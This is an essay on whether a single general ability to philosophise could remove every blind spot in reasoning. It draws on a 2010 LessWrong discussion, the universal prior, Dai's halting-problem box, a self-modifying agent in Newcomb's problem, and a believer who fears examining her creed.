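# Whether one general ability to philosophise, given enough intelligence, could overcome every blind spot in reasoning

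## The question and where it comes from

A blind spot in reasoning is a systematic error that the reasoner does not ordinarily notice. People have discovered some of their own. For most of history nobody had a concept of probability or noticed the lack of one, yet an insurance clerk today can point out mistakes about chance that an ancient scholar had no words for. How people find such errors, and whether the same means could in principle find all of them, are open questions that involve both the theory of knowledge and the study of the mind. One answer is that people use a single general ability to philosophise, together with enough intelligence. A rival answer is that they use many rough rules of thumb that seldom all fail together. Participants in an online discussion in 2010 proposed both answers in a few lines and barely developed them.

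### The exchange of 2010

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, started the discussion. According to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he is known for his work on cryptography and digital currency and for long-standing work in AI safety, decision theory and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dai (2010) asked why philosophy works as well as it does. He asked because he believed that building a safe artificial intelligence would require people either to solve most of the open problems of philosophy or to understand philosophising well enough to program it, and he thought programming it looked slightly easier.

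Dai's main example of progress was the theory of rational belief and choice. It went from no concept of probability to gambles and expected value, then to subjective probability and Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Later came expected utility maximisation, under which an agent picks the act with the best probability-weighted outcome, and the universal prior, a starting assignment of probabilities built from all possible computer programs. Dai thought that by 2010 people had begun to see that even these later ideas were probably wrong or incomplete.

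Evolution gives little reason to expect an ability to philosophise. It has no foresight, and it is hard to see how a talent for philosophical questions helped a forager or an early farmer survive or have children. Intelligence alone does not seem to explain the ability, because one can describe a machine that applies Bayesian updating and the universal prior perfectly but could never discover a fault in either. Dai listed a few possible explanations, including dumb luck and a by-product of selection for something else, and said he could not tell which was right.

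Several commenters doubted that there was anything to explain. One objected that professional philosophers agree on almost nothing, including the achievements on Dai's list. Another thought that people now know the range of possible positions much better without knowing which are true. A third parodied the post's passage on philosophy's surprising effectiveness by substituting astronomy, arguing that foragers had no use for galaxies either, yet human eyes turned out to be good enough to begin studying them. The parody has some force, because organs and capacities often serve purposes that played no part in their evolution. A modest amount of philosophical progress may therefore need no special explanation, but a narrower puzzle remains about errors that interfere with their own discovery.

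That puzzle came up further down the thread, when one commenter supposed that humans had a blind spot like that of Dai's machine, one that hides itself so that they would never notice it. The commenter called such a blind spot "self-shadowing" and concluded that what needs explaining is why people have a fair number of blind spots that they do eventually notice. Another participant agreed but also asked why people have fewer self-shadowing blind spots than one would expect, given how evolution works. This participant wrote that nobody could be sure the number was zero, but that there was "a reasonable chance" of it, because a single ability to philosophise might be "sufficient (given enough raw intelligence) to overcome all such blind spots".

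Someone replied that the opposite explanation works too, since people use "so many unrelated heuristics that there's no single area where they all fail simultaneously". The next question in the thread is still the most important one for the rival view. When some heuristics fail and others succeed, what process decides between their different results, and should that process be called philosophical ability? The reply was that no central process is needed, because some heuristics might carry more weight than others, or they might settle into a balance. The person who proposed this added that there was no evidence for any of it.

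### What the terms mean

A man always allows twenty minutes for a drive that takes thirty-five. He blames each late arrival on that day's traffic and does not see the pattern. This blind spot is ordinary because writing down his travel times for a week would expose it, and the error does not stop him from doing so.

A self-shadowing blind spot disables the thinking that would reveal it, so the reasoner would never detect it unaided. Suppose a woman forgets promises and also forgets that she forgot them. When she wonders how reliable her memory is, she searches it for failures and finds none. Searching harder only reassures her more, because she is checking her memory with that same memory. She would need someone else, such as a friend, to point out the failures.

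The word "unaided" therefore matters, and so does who counts as the reasoner. One commenter under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* described humanity as a "fragmented philosopher", made up of many people, each with many intuitions. An error that no individual could find alone may be an ordinary blind spot for humanity, provided that other people don't share it and can point it out. If everyone shares the error, there is nobody to do so. The hope expressed in 2010 was about humanity as a whole, which is the harder case to check.

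The ability to philosophise is the capacity to question and revise one's own concepts, assumptions and methods where no established method applies. Dai similarly described philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) as what people do with confusing questions, or with questions for which they have no other established methodology. Raw intelligence is the power to search, compute and learn by a given method. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, examined 100 to 200 million positions per second, according to a participant in the 2010 thread, but had no means of questioning the procedure it used. The same contrast underlies a worry that Forethought put to Dai, that the philosophical and strategic competence of AI systems will lag dangerously behind their raw capabilities in coding, mathematics and science.

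It is disputed whether the ability to philosophise is distinct from raw intelligence. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarises the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and much less distinct from the other sciences than many philosophers believe. If Williamson is right, the ability to philosophise may be ordinary inquiry applied to unusual questions. A defender of the 2010 suggestion could accept that, but would have to explain what the ability adds to a large amount of raw intelligence.

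### The two hypotheses

The single-ability hypothesis is that one ability to philosophise, given enough raw intelligence, is sufficient to remove every blind spot. The many-heuristics hypothesis is that people escape blind spots because they use many loosely coordinated heuristics, rules of thumb that work in many cases but are guaranteed in none, and these seldom all fail on the same question. The commenter who proposed the idea made the stronger claim that there is "no single area" where they all fail together. The weaker version is easier to believe, but it means some blind spots could remain, because an error can persist on any question where every heuristic fails.

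The single-ability and many-heuristics hypotheses are less opposed than they seemed in the thread, because the first is about what would be enough for any reasoner with the ability and the intelligence, while the second is about what people actually rely on. They could both be true. A sufficiently intelligent philosopher might be able to remove every error, even if people, who are not that intelligent, rely on a jumble of rules that check one another.

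A mixture is also possible, and a later comment in the thread comes close to describing one. The commenter expected evolution to produce various heuristics independently, and then something that tries to make a consistent whole out of them, which is roughly what people do when they philosophise. On this picture, the heuristics produce disagreements and a more general capacity resolves them. An arbiter here means whatever part of a reasoner decides which side to believe. An error can survive because the heuristics all give the same wrong answer, leaving the arbiter nothing to settle, or because they disagree and the arbiter picks the wrong side. Adding heuristics helps with the first kind of error if the new ones are different enough from the old. It does little to correct a bad arbiter, and may lead to more mistakes by creating more disagreements for it to resolve.

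Both hypotheses could also be false. For example, all human heuristics might rest on one mistaken assumption, inherited from the same evolutionary past, that humans cannot question even though they can question others. If there were many such assumptions, the heuristics would often fail together, and no amount of added intelligence would help. People would still correct many lesser errors, write histories of their intellectual progress, and think they had few blind spots.

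Both views could also be false for a less gloomy reason. Some participants in the 2010 thread held that mathematics and science had made most of the progress on questions that philosophers claim as their own. Perhaps people correct their errors mainly because predictions fail and experiments come out wrong, however well they philosophise and however varied their heuristics. The thread does not settle how much correction happens this way. This explanation would cover errors with observable consequences far better than errors about, say, what makes a choice rational, where it is often unclear what a failed prediction would look like.

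### Three readings of "enough raw intelligence"

Nobody in the thread said how much intelligence is enough, or whether humans have it, so "given enough intelligence" could mean at least three claims of very different strength.

On the one-level reading, there is a level of intelligence *L* at or above which any reasoner who can philosophise removes all blind spots. On the case-by-case reading, each blind spot *b* has its own sufficient level *L(b)*, and there may be no single level high enough for all of them. On the limit reading, a reasoner who reflects forever removes each blind spot eventually, but there may be no time by which all of them are gone.

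The one-level reading implies the case-by-case reading, but the converse can fail. Suppose there are infinitely many blind spots, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and overcoming blind spot *n* requires intelligence of level *n*. Each can be overcome, yet a reasoner at level 1,000 still has infinitely many left. If the number of blind spots is finite, we can let *L* be the largest *L(b)*, and the two readings seem equivalent. But this assumes that extra intelligence never brings back an old error or creates a new one. That is not obviously true, because a more intelligent reasoner can build more elaborate theories and make mistakes in them that a simpler mind had no opportunity to make.

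Time plays the same part in the limit reading. If a civilisation removes blind spot *n* in century *n*, every error is eventually corrected, but some remain in every century. The civilisation also cannot tell from its record how far along it is, because a long run of successful corrections looks the same whether ten errors remain or infinitely many.

The conditions under which the hope of 2010 comes true differ between the readings. The participant who voiced it described self-shadowing blind spots as oversights that people will never detect, so the hope is about the whole future and is compatible with many errors now. (This description is slightly too broad, because people might never detect an error that is simply too hard for them, even if it disables none of their thinking.) Under the one-level reading, the hope comes true if humanity, perhaps with the help of machines, ever reaches *L*.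 Under the case-by-case reading, it comes true only if intelligence keeps rising past every required level, or if all those levels happen to lie below the ceiling. Under the limit reading, intelligence need not rise, but a civilisation must go on reflecting forever and its reflection must keep working.

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, criticised the Long Reflection, a proposal that humanity should think at length before making irreversible choices, for seeming to imply that humans' main problem is a shortage of time to think. He did not believe that AI systems that sincerely helped people think more would be enough to make things turn out well. If a blind spot disables the thinking that would expose it, more of the same thinking will not expose it. Endless reflection removes every error only if those reflecting already have some way to detect every error, which is what the single-ability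 hypothesis was supposed to establish.

### The selection problem

Suppose a historian collects forty blind spots from the history of thought and finds that people overcame all forty by thinking about them. This finding would not support a very general power of self-correction, because a blind spot gets into the collection only after somebody has detected it. The probability that all forty turn out to be detectable is 1 whether humanity has no self-shadowing blind spots or nine for every ordinary one, since the self-shadowing ones could not have entered the collection. The ordinary rule for weighing evidence is to multiply the prior odds between the two possibilities by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the odds do not change.

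One commenter in the thread, who had defended a mistaken view of the universal prior, took two days to work through the opposing argument, then apologised to everyone and remarked that the misconception seemed to be popular. This is a good example of error correction, though it took another person's help. It is on record because the correction succeeded. If all the participants shared a misconception that none of them could see, the thread would contain no similar apology for it.

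This casts doubt on the premise that people have "fewer" self-shadowing blind spots than expected. That comparison needs an expected number and an observed one, but the observed number of undetected errors is zero for good and bad reasoners alike. If forty blind spots are known, the total could be forty-two or four thousand. A theory of how evolution shapes minds could in principle supply an independent estimate of the total, but nobody in 2010 offered one. The commenter who first raised the subject made the more careful claim that people have a fair number of blind spots which they later notice. This can be observed and does call for an explanation. Either a single ability or many heuristics might explain it, but the hope of eliminating every blind spot goes well beyond explaining that observation.

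Two other comments under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* point to related selection effects. One is that people tend to reclassify a philosophical question as mathematics or science once it has a definite answer, so what is still called philosophy always looks stuck. This hides philosophy's successes, whereas the list of known blind spots leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. The other is that only minds capable of abstract reflection wonder why they are capable of it, so the fact that the question arises is weak evidence about how likely evolution was to produce such minds.

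The known cases can still show how people detected errors, though not how many remain. An error might have been exposed by an argument, a clash between two intuitions, an instrument, or a stranger with different habits of thought. A long series of corrections that all began with a clash of intuitions would favour the heuristics view. Corrections that began with someone questioning a premise on which every intuition agreed would be harder to explain on that view.

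Studying a reasoner from outside is another way to get around the selection. People can see, or believe they can see, what is wrong with Dai's Bayesian machine, although the machine cannot. If an observer can list a reasoner's errors beforehand, the observer can measure what share of them the reasoner finds without help, counting failures as well as successes. No such observer is available for humanity as a whole, so any conclusion about humanity has to be drawn by analogy from individual people or artificial reasoners.

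## How an error can hide from the reasoner who has it

Nobody can list humanity's errors in advance, but we can imagine a reasoner with a particular error and work out whether it would ever notice. The 2010 discussion and the older exchanges behind it provide three good examples: a machine that cannot consider a certain possibility, an agent that rewrites its own decision rule but stops halfway, and a believer who expects damnation for doubting. Each error goes unnoticed for a different reason, and more raw intelligence would affect each reasoner differently.

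### A missing hypothesis

A Bayesian reasoner begins with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. These starting probabilities are its prior. When evidence *E* arrives, it revises the probability of each hypothesis *H* by Bayes' rule:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

Here P(*E* | *H*) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*E*) is how probable the evidence was overall. The rule multiplies the hypothesis's starting probability, so a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

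If a listener starts with any probability above zero, enough evidence can persuade them of a true claim. Suppose a salesman says his box always answers a hard kind of yes-or-no question correctly. The only alternative is that the box guesses, with a probability of 1/2 of being right each time. A listener gives the claim one chance in a billion, and each right answer doubles the odds in its favour. After 20 right answers the odds are about 1 to 1,000. After 30 they have grown by a factor of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and the claim is slightly more likely than not. After 40 the listener is more than 99.9 per cent sure. A second listener who started at zero and heard the same 40 answers still attributes them all to luck.

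Never giving anything a probability of zero isn't enough to avoid this mistake, because a hypothesis can be missing from the list altogether, and then it has no probability for the evidence to change. Adding an entry for "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, as one of the 2010 commenters pointed out, because nobody can work out how probable the evidence would be if none of the above were true.

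The universal prior looks like a cure because its list is so long. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s, treated all observations as one string of 0s and 1s and every computer program that could print such a string as a hypothesis about where it came from. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior probability of seeing a string that begins with *x* is the sum of these weights:

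*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

(The sum leaves out programs that only add useless bits to a shorter one.) To predict the next bit, the machine discards every program whose output doesn't match the bits so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. After a long run of zeros, a short program that prints zeros forever will usually have far more weight than a longer one that prints ten thousand zeros and then switches to ones. The prior is therefore a numerical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and it covers every pattern a computer could produce.

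### The alien box

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The answers would be valuable. For example, a short program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Knowing whether this program ever stops would settle a question that mathematicians have failed to answer since 1742.

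In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagined aliens who tell Earth that some laws of physics are not computable and that they can make black boxes that solve the halting problem. They give away one sample and offer to sell more, on the condition that nobody opens the boxes. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud forbids anyone to buy more. It reasons with the universal prior, under which every hypothesis is a program, and no program can solve the halting problem. It therefore gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

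Dai thought that some evidence would persuade people to believe the aliens, so the universal prior had failed to capture what people mean by learning from experience. He also looked for repairs. An obvious one is to build the prior from more powerful imaginary computers that can solve the halting problem for ordinary computers. But those computers have a halting problem of their own that they cannot solve, and the new prior gives zero probability to a box that can solve it.

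Dai's more ambitious repair replaced programs with descriptions in the language of set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. Each description of length *l*, in an alphabet of *n* symbols, adds *n*^(−*l*) to the probability of the object it describes. This prior allows for halting boxes and much stranger things. It still gives zero probability to a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true, because a universe containing one has no finite description in the language. Dai ended by asking whether induction is impossible to formalise, whether people have yet to find the right formalism, or whether the intuition that there should be one is flawed.

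He later generalised the problem in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, using a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Roughly, Tarski proved that no sufficiently rich formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. A device that sorts the language's true sentences from its false ones therefore has no description in that language, and a prior built from descriptions in the language assigns it zero probability. People can describe the device in a richer language, but that language cannot define truth for its own sentences either.

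One participant replied that Solomonoff's method is not to blame, since Tarski's theorem limits every language. Dai agreed that the difficulty is wider, but still wanted either a method that gives such a device some positive probability for any formal language, or a principled reason why it should get none. Another participant suggested that the device is impossible anyway. If it could report all truths about the universe and was itself part of the universe, someone could ask it a question whose true answer is that it will answer "no". Dai answered that his device reports only truths about a particular logic, so the paradox does not arise. His answer seems right to me only in the sense that matters here, which is that a reasoner should be able to consider the device even if physics turns out to forbid it.

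Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, offered a shorter argument that does not depend on any particular language. It starts with any probability distribution *P* over the whole numbers and a tiny probability that is easy to write down, such as one divided by a tower of powers of three that is trillions of levels high. The number *x* is the smallest to which *P* assigns less than that probability. This description of *x* is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give *x* far more probability than *P* does. *P* is therefore not a universal prior, and the same argument works against any replacement. Critics objected that the description does not provide a way to compute *x*, and that Solomonoff's prior gives weight only to descriptions that do. Dai asked in reply how anyone could rule out uncomputable physics that would let somebody build a device to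 find *x* and show it to us.

### Could anyone recognise such a box?

The contrast between the stubborn machine and the sensible humans assumes that people could find good evidence for the aliens' claim. Hal Finney (2005) doubted this in *Re*, a reply to Dai on the same mailing list. Some problems, like a jigsaw puzzle, are hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. Computer scientists call problems with quickly checkable solutions NP, and most suspect, though nobody has proved, that some of them have no quick method of solution. Suppose that suspicion is wrong and the aliens have found a quick method for all of them. If the box correctly answers a problem the scientists have already solved, that may show only that the aliens have better computers. If it answers one the scientists cannot solve but can check, the aliens could have done so with the quick method alone.

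The box's two possible answers are also not equally easy to check. Anyone patient enough can confirm that a program stops by running it, but people can confirm that a program runs forever only if they have a proof, which the aliens could have had too. A fraudulent box might run each program for an extremely long time and, if it hasn't stopped, guess that it never will.

These doubts change the earlier calculation, which treated guessing as the only alternative to a true halting box. Suppose a listener assigns a probability of one in a billion to a true halting box, one in a million to an ordinary but extremely fast computer, and nearly all the rest to guessing. After 30 right answers, guessing is about as probable as a true box, but the fast computer is a thousand times as probable as either. More right answers will not change the ratio between the fast computer and the true box if the fast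 computer would also have got them right. The listener ends up almost certain that the box gives good answers but that the aliens are lying about why it does.

Finney added that the box would probably be worth the money anyway. The logician Harvey Friedman, who had imagined a similar crystal ball before Dai came up with his box, was more hopeful. He believed that subtle probabilistic arguments could show that a genuine one was genuine. Even if he was wrong, if the aliens relented and let people open the box and study its physics, the evidence could raise the listener's probability above one in a billion, but it could not move the machine's from zero.

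### Predicting well without believing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, replied that Dai had misdescribed the machine. He argued that the universal prior is an attempt to predict at least as well as any computable method, whatever the universe is like, and does not assume that the universe is computable.

The argument depends on how one scores a predictor. Let its penalty for each bit be −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. A predictor that gave 1/2 pays one bit, and one that gave 1/1,024 pays ten. The universal prior is in effect a weighted mixture of all computable predictors. If a predictor μ has the weight *w* in the mixture, then *M*(*x*) is at least *w* × μ(*x*) for every string *x*, and taking logarithms gives

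−log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μ(*x*) + log₂(1/*w*)

The left side is the machine's total penalty, and the first term on the right is its rival's. The machine's total penalty can therefore exceed its rival's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the string is and whatever produces it. If a scientist's entire way of making predictions would fit into a program of a billion bits, the machine's total penalty will never exceed hers by more than about a billion bits.

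The scientist's rule for the alien box is something like "whenever we can check an answer, it turns out to be right". A computer can follow that rule, so the mixture contains it, and the machine soon predicts that the box's answers will be right. The commenter who took two days to change his mind in 2010 had missed this because he thought the hypotheses were programs that generate universes, when they are programs that generate observations. With hypotheses of the second kind, the guardian in Dai's story would not attribute the box's record to luck and would have no reason to stop people from buying more.

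Dai accepted that a computable human could not beat the machine at pure prediction, at least when both must state their probabilities as ordinary numbers. But he thought a belief could be more than a forecast of the next observation. "This box solves the halting problem" is a claim about all programs, including those nobody will ever run. The machine can act in every test as though the claim were true and still be unable to represent the claim itself.

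Dai first tried to show that the missing belief can put the machine at a disadvantage by imagining an opponent with uncomputable powers, which works out what the machine will predict and then produces the opposite. Someone who always predicts 0 would get infinitely more predictions right than the machine. Yudkowsky replied that the number of right predictions is a poor measure. The machine's probabilities would move towards 50 per cent, so although it would always guess wrong, it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the sequence as coin tosses. He asked for an example without a malicious superintelligence.

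Dai's next example used the busy beaver numbers. BB(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that a simple computer with *n* internal states can print before stopping, and it eventually grows faster than any function that a program can calculate. In each round of Dai's game, a player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 always pays a tiny sum, 1/2¹⁰⁰. A bet on 0 pays 1, but only in rare rounds, and the gaps between them are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. A player who knows the rules cannot calculate when the next rare round will come, but she can prove that the gaps become so long that the tiny sums from a single gap add up to far more than 1. After the first few rounds, she therefore always bets on 1.

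The machine doesn't. After each rare round, it gives some probability to the next one falling at an easily described spot, such as after a gap twice as long as the last. When that probability is above 1/2¹⁰⁰, it bets on 0 and wins nothing. New spots of this kind keep turning up, so its total losses to the person grow without limit, although each loss is tiny.

A reader in 2010 objected that the person knows the rule of the game while the machine starts from nothing. Dai answered that the universal prior's usual guarantee is supposed to hold even against rivals with a head start, which is true of the guarantee about prediction. He admitted that it was a deep problem to explain how a person could come to recognise busy beaver numbers without a hint. Yudkowsky eventually conceded that in an uncomputable world, someone who reasons in a logical language might make better decisions than the machine,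 though not better predictions of what they would see.

The machine's blind spot is therefore real, but smaller than the fraud inspector story suggests. It affects what the machine can believe and, in some unusual games, how it bets. Whether it matters in practice depends on whether the universe contains anything uncomputable, which nobody knows.

More intelligence would not remove this blind spot. The machine already considers every program at once, which no physical computer could do, and it still misses the hypothesis because it lacks another way of writing hypotheses down. People presumably have computable brains, yet they can write "a box that solves the halting problem" and reason about it, as can a modest theorem-proving program. One participant in the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggested starting with the history of how humans came up with the concept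 of uncomputability. A good answer might show what an ability to philosophise adds to computing power.

### What happens when the machine is real

Nobody can build the machine described so far, because the universal prior is uncomputable. Its defenders usually reply that one can approximate it, for example by cutting off the search for programs after a fixed time. Another objection is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and a prior based on an odd language might predict that a long run of zeros will turn into ones. Defenders reply that predictions from priors based on any two languages will almost surely converge as evidence accumulates.

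The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that the two replies are incompatible. An argument of Hilary Putnam's implies that every computable prior gives zero probability to some sequence that a computer could produce. Two computable approximations to the universal prior may rule out different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed ever to agree, and the same evidence may even drive them further apart. The defender must therefore either keep the guarantee of agreement with a method nobody can use, or use an approximation and give up the guarantee. One could insist that all approximations rule out the same sequences, but that would build in the sort of assumption about the world that the universal prior was meant to avoid.

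Neth doubts that a physical being can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense, since everything it does comes from a computable process. This doubt counts against a possible defence, that the uncomputable prior is what the reasoner really believes and the approximation is only a tool she uses to calculate.

Real reasoners, then, can lack hypotheses even in a computable world, though raw intelligence does help. A longer search covers more programs, so it may include a pattern that a shorter search missed, but it will still miss some other pattern. This resembles the case-by-case reading of "enough raw intelligence". It also gives some support to the idea that variety protects against error, because one approximation may give a good chance to a sequence that another rules out.

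### A rule that repairs itself only in part

The Bayesian machine never tries to change its own rules. An agent that does try may still keep part of an error, because it has to use its existing rules to decide which changes are worth making. One participant in 2010 suggested a toy model of this, based on Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already studied her. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

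| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both boxes get $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the player should still take both, because one should choose the act with the best effects and nothing she does now can affect what is in the closed box. Whether that box is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

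Suppose an agent follows causal decision theory and can rewrite its own program. On Monday it learns that it will play two of these games on Wednesday. The predictor in one game studied it on Sunday, and the predictor in the other will study it on Tuesday. For simplicity, assume both predictors are always right.

The agent can see that Tuesday's predictor will examine whatever program the agent has by then. If the agent rewrites itself now to take one box in that game, this will cause the predictor to put in the million, so the rewriting is the right choice under causal decision theory. Sunday's predictor has already either filled its box or left it empty, so a promise to take one box there would only lose the agent $1,000. The agent therefore adopts the rule "take one box if the prediction comes after Monday's rewriting, and otherwise take both". On Wednesday it collects $1,000,000 from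 Tuesday's game and $1,000 from Sunday's.

If taking both boxes is a mistake, the agent has corrected it only for the future. It won't extend the new rule to Sunday's game, because it still expects that doing so would lose $1,000. It may even be pleased with its ability to revise its own principles. A faster mind would calculate the dates and payoffs more reliably but stop at the same point.

More intelligence might help in one way. A clever agent could wonder how Sunday's predictor managed to be so accurate. If the predictor ran a detailed simulation of Wednesday's choice, the agent cannot be sure that it is not the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice affects what goes into the closed box. So if it wants the real agent to be rich and thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that it is the simulation, taking one box has the better expected effects. But if the predictor relied on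 a questionnaire or on statistics about similar agents, the agent has no such reason to change its mind.

Causal decision theorists would deny that any of this is a failure. In their view, the agent acted correctly in both games, because it changed its program when doing so would gain a million dollars and refused to give up $1,000 when doing so would gain nothing. Those who take one box are richer because the predictor rewards irrationality, and someone facing an empty box can't fill it by giving up the $1,000. The model illustrates a blind spot only by a standard that these theorists reject.

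The agent's behaviour on Wednesday seems wrong by its own standard. Had it learned of the games on Saturday, before either predictor studied it, it would have rewritten itself to take one box in both. The causal theorist can reply that its situation has changed, just as a man who would have bought fire insurance last week has no reason to pay the premium after his house has burned down. The dispute is largely about whether this comparison is fair. One side thinks a rational agent should stick to the policy it would have wanted from the start, and the other thinks only the effects it can still bring about should count.

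The same pattern can occur where nobody disputes the standard. Suppose a bookkeeper finds that her spreadsheet rounds in the wrong direction. She fixes the formula for future accounts but leaves last year's alone, because her rule is that signed accounts are correct. The rule stops her from using what she has learned to correct the old mistakes. Working faster would not help her, but an auditor could find the errors in an afternoon by checking the receipts. Newcomb's problem has no such independent record, so it is harder to say whether the self-modifying agent has a blind spot or just holds an unpopular view.

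### A belief that forbids its own examination

The participant who proposed the self-modifying agent also gave devout Catholics as an example he considered less controversial. These Catholics were convinced that merely thinking about whether God might not exist would send them to hell. Such a believer can conceive of the hypothesis that God does not exist, and may have a good rule of choice, but has a strong reason not to examine the hypothesis.

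Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident in a creed according to which God punishes doubters. She regards the punishment as a loss of 1,000 units. If the creed is false and she examines it, she will find that out and gain 50 units from living without a false belief. The expected value of examining it is

0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 50 = −895

If she leaves the creed alone, she neither gains nor loses. Given what she believes, she is right not to examine it by ordinary standards of rational choice. But if the creed is false, her confidence in it is mistaken, and that confidence is why she will not discover the mistake.

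Someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at evidence if looking does no harm in itself, because she can always ignore the evidence and act as she would have done anyway. This rule doesn't apply to the believer, because looking does do harm if the creed is true. The more confident she is in the creed, the more harm she expects from testing it.

Greater intelligence would help her do the calculation, but the calculation is already correct. More intelligence might even make things worse, since a perceptive believer can recognise sooner which questions lead towards doubt, and avoid them. She may also avoid the calculation, because multiplying by 0.1 means admitting a one in ten chance that the creed is false, which sounds a lot like doubting it. The calculation is better understood as an outsider's account of her reluctance than as something she would write down.

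She can still come across evidence she did not look for. Perhaps the priest announces that the world will end on a certain Friday, and it doesn't. Perhaps she is translating an old chronicle for unrelated reasons and discovers that a miracle story she grew up with was added two centuries later. She hasn't chosen to examine anything, so the expected loss of 895 plays no part, and her confidence may fall before she can prevent it. Intelligence can help indirectly here, because a learned and observant person will run into more of these surprises and understand what they imply.

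But a small surprise is not enough to make her examine the creed deliberately. Examining it is worthwhile only when 1,000*c* is less than 50(1 − *c*), which means her confidence *c* must be below about 4.8 per cent. At even odds, examining it would still have an expected value of −475. To get from 90 per cent to the threshold, her odds have to fall from 9 to 1 in favour of the creed to 1 to 20 against it, a factor of 180. That would take eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the creed is false as if it is true, and until she had them she would still be afraid to check, even as her confidence fell.

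The result also depends heavily on the size of the threat. If damnation is infinitely bad, no finite gain can outweigh it, and examining the creed looks like a terrible idea at any probability above zero. Ordinary evidence can make her confidence in the creed arbitrarily small, but only something that the creed rules out completely could reduce it to zero. Her problem is then the reverse of the Bayesian machine's, which cannot raise a probability from zero.

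She might also come to think that a just God would not punish an honest question, which would reduce the threat but leave the rest of her creed intact. Or she might meet equally devout people who believe that everyone who fails to question her religion will be punished. If she found their religion about as credible as her own, the two threats would roughly cancel, and the possible gain of 50 would start to matter again. But if she is 90 per cent confident in her own creed, she can give theirs only a small probability.

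Refusing to examine a belief can be reasonable. A man who has given up drinking may be wise not to reconsider the decision every evening, and a patent office can reasonably decline to study yet another perpetual motion machine. The participant who raised the example of the Catholics thought that every person and every community, including himself and LessWrong, refuses to challenge some beliefs, sometimes for good reason. The believer's case is different because her reason for not examining the belief comes from the belief itself, whereas the man who has stopped drinking can point to his medical records.

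If a believer and her neighbours all expect damnation for doubting, they may send away anyone who raises an objection. Those who remain can then truthfully say they have never met a sensible person who disagreed.

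## How a single ability to philosophise might work

The Bayesian machine, the self-modifying agent and the frightened believer each had an error that more computing power would not remove, so a defender of the single-ability hypothesis has to say what an ability to philosophise adds. The best answer is that people can examine anything they think with. The machine cannot evaluate the prior it uses, but a person who learns about that prior can question it within minutes, and can then question her reasons for doubting it. If every rule is open to this kind of questioning, every error can eventually be found, and raw intelligence only affects how long that takes.

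A cheap computer can run any program that an expensive one can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps all minds that can question their own assumptions can likewise reach the same corrections, and differ only in speed. But the ability to run any program doesn't include the ability to choose the right one, and a person who can question any assumption may question a false one and still decide to keep it.

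### Where the ability might come from

Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* gives three possible explanations of human philosophical ability. Almost all possible minds may have it, in which case the Bayesian machine is a rare exception. Evolution may have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or the ability may be rare, and humans got it by luck.

The single-ability hypothesis is compatible with all three explanations of the ability's origin, because it is about what the ability can do, and a lucky accident could be as powerful as a common trait. But the explanations give different grounds for optimism. If almost any mind that thinks well can philosophise, something about thinking in general probably leads to the ability, and one can hope that it works in general too, though all minds could still share the same gap. If the ability is a side effect, it is likely to be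 reliable only where philosophy resembles the task that evolution was selecting for. If it is luck, there is no particular reason to expect it to overcome every blind spot.

Most suggestions in the thread treated the ability to philosophise as a side effect of other abilities. One commenter mentioned the theory that people evolved to make and understand arguments through runaway sexual selection for manipulating others and resisting manipulation. Another thought that the descendants of good storytellers and political debaters should be able to philosophise, "albeit not terribly well", and that this is what we see. On either account, people should be good at finding faults in an opponent's case but would have much less practice at finding them in premises the whole tribe accepts, since attacking those is a poor way to win over an audience. Errors that everyone shares matter most to the hope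 of 2010.

A more promising suggestion is that, because DNA can hold only a limited amount of information, evolution may have given infants tools for learning basic concepts instead of the concepts themselves. The commenter's example was object permanence, the understanding that a toy under a blanket still exists, although psychologists disagree about how much of this infants have to learn. If children build their picture of the world with general tools, adults may be able to use the same tools to build stranger pictures. This side effect would be unusually broad because the tools' original task was to form and revise concepts.

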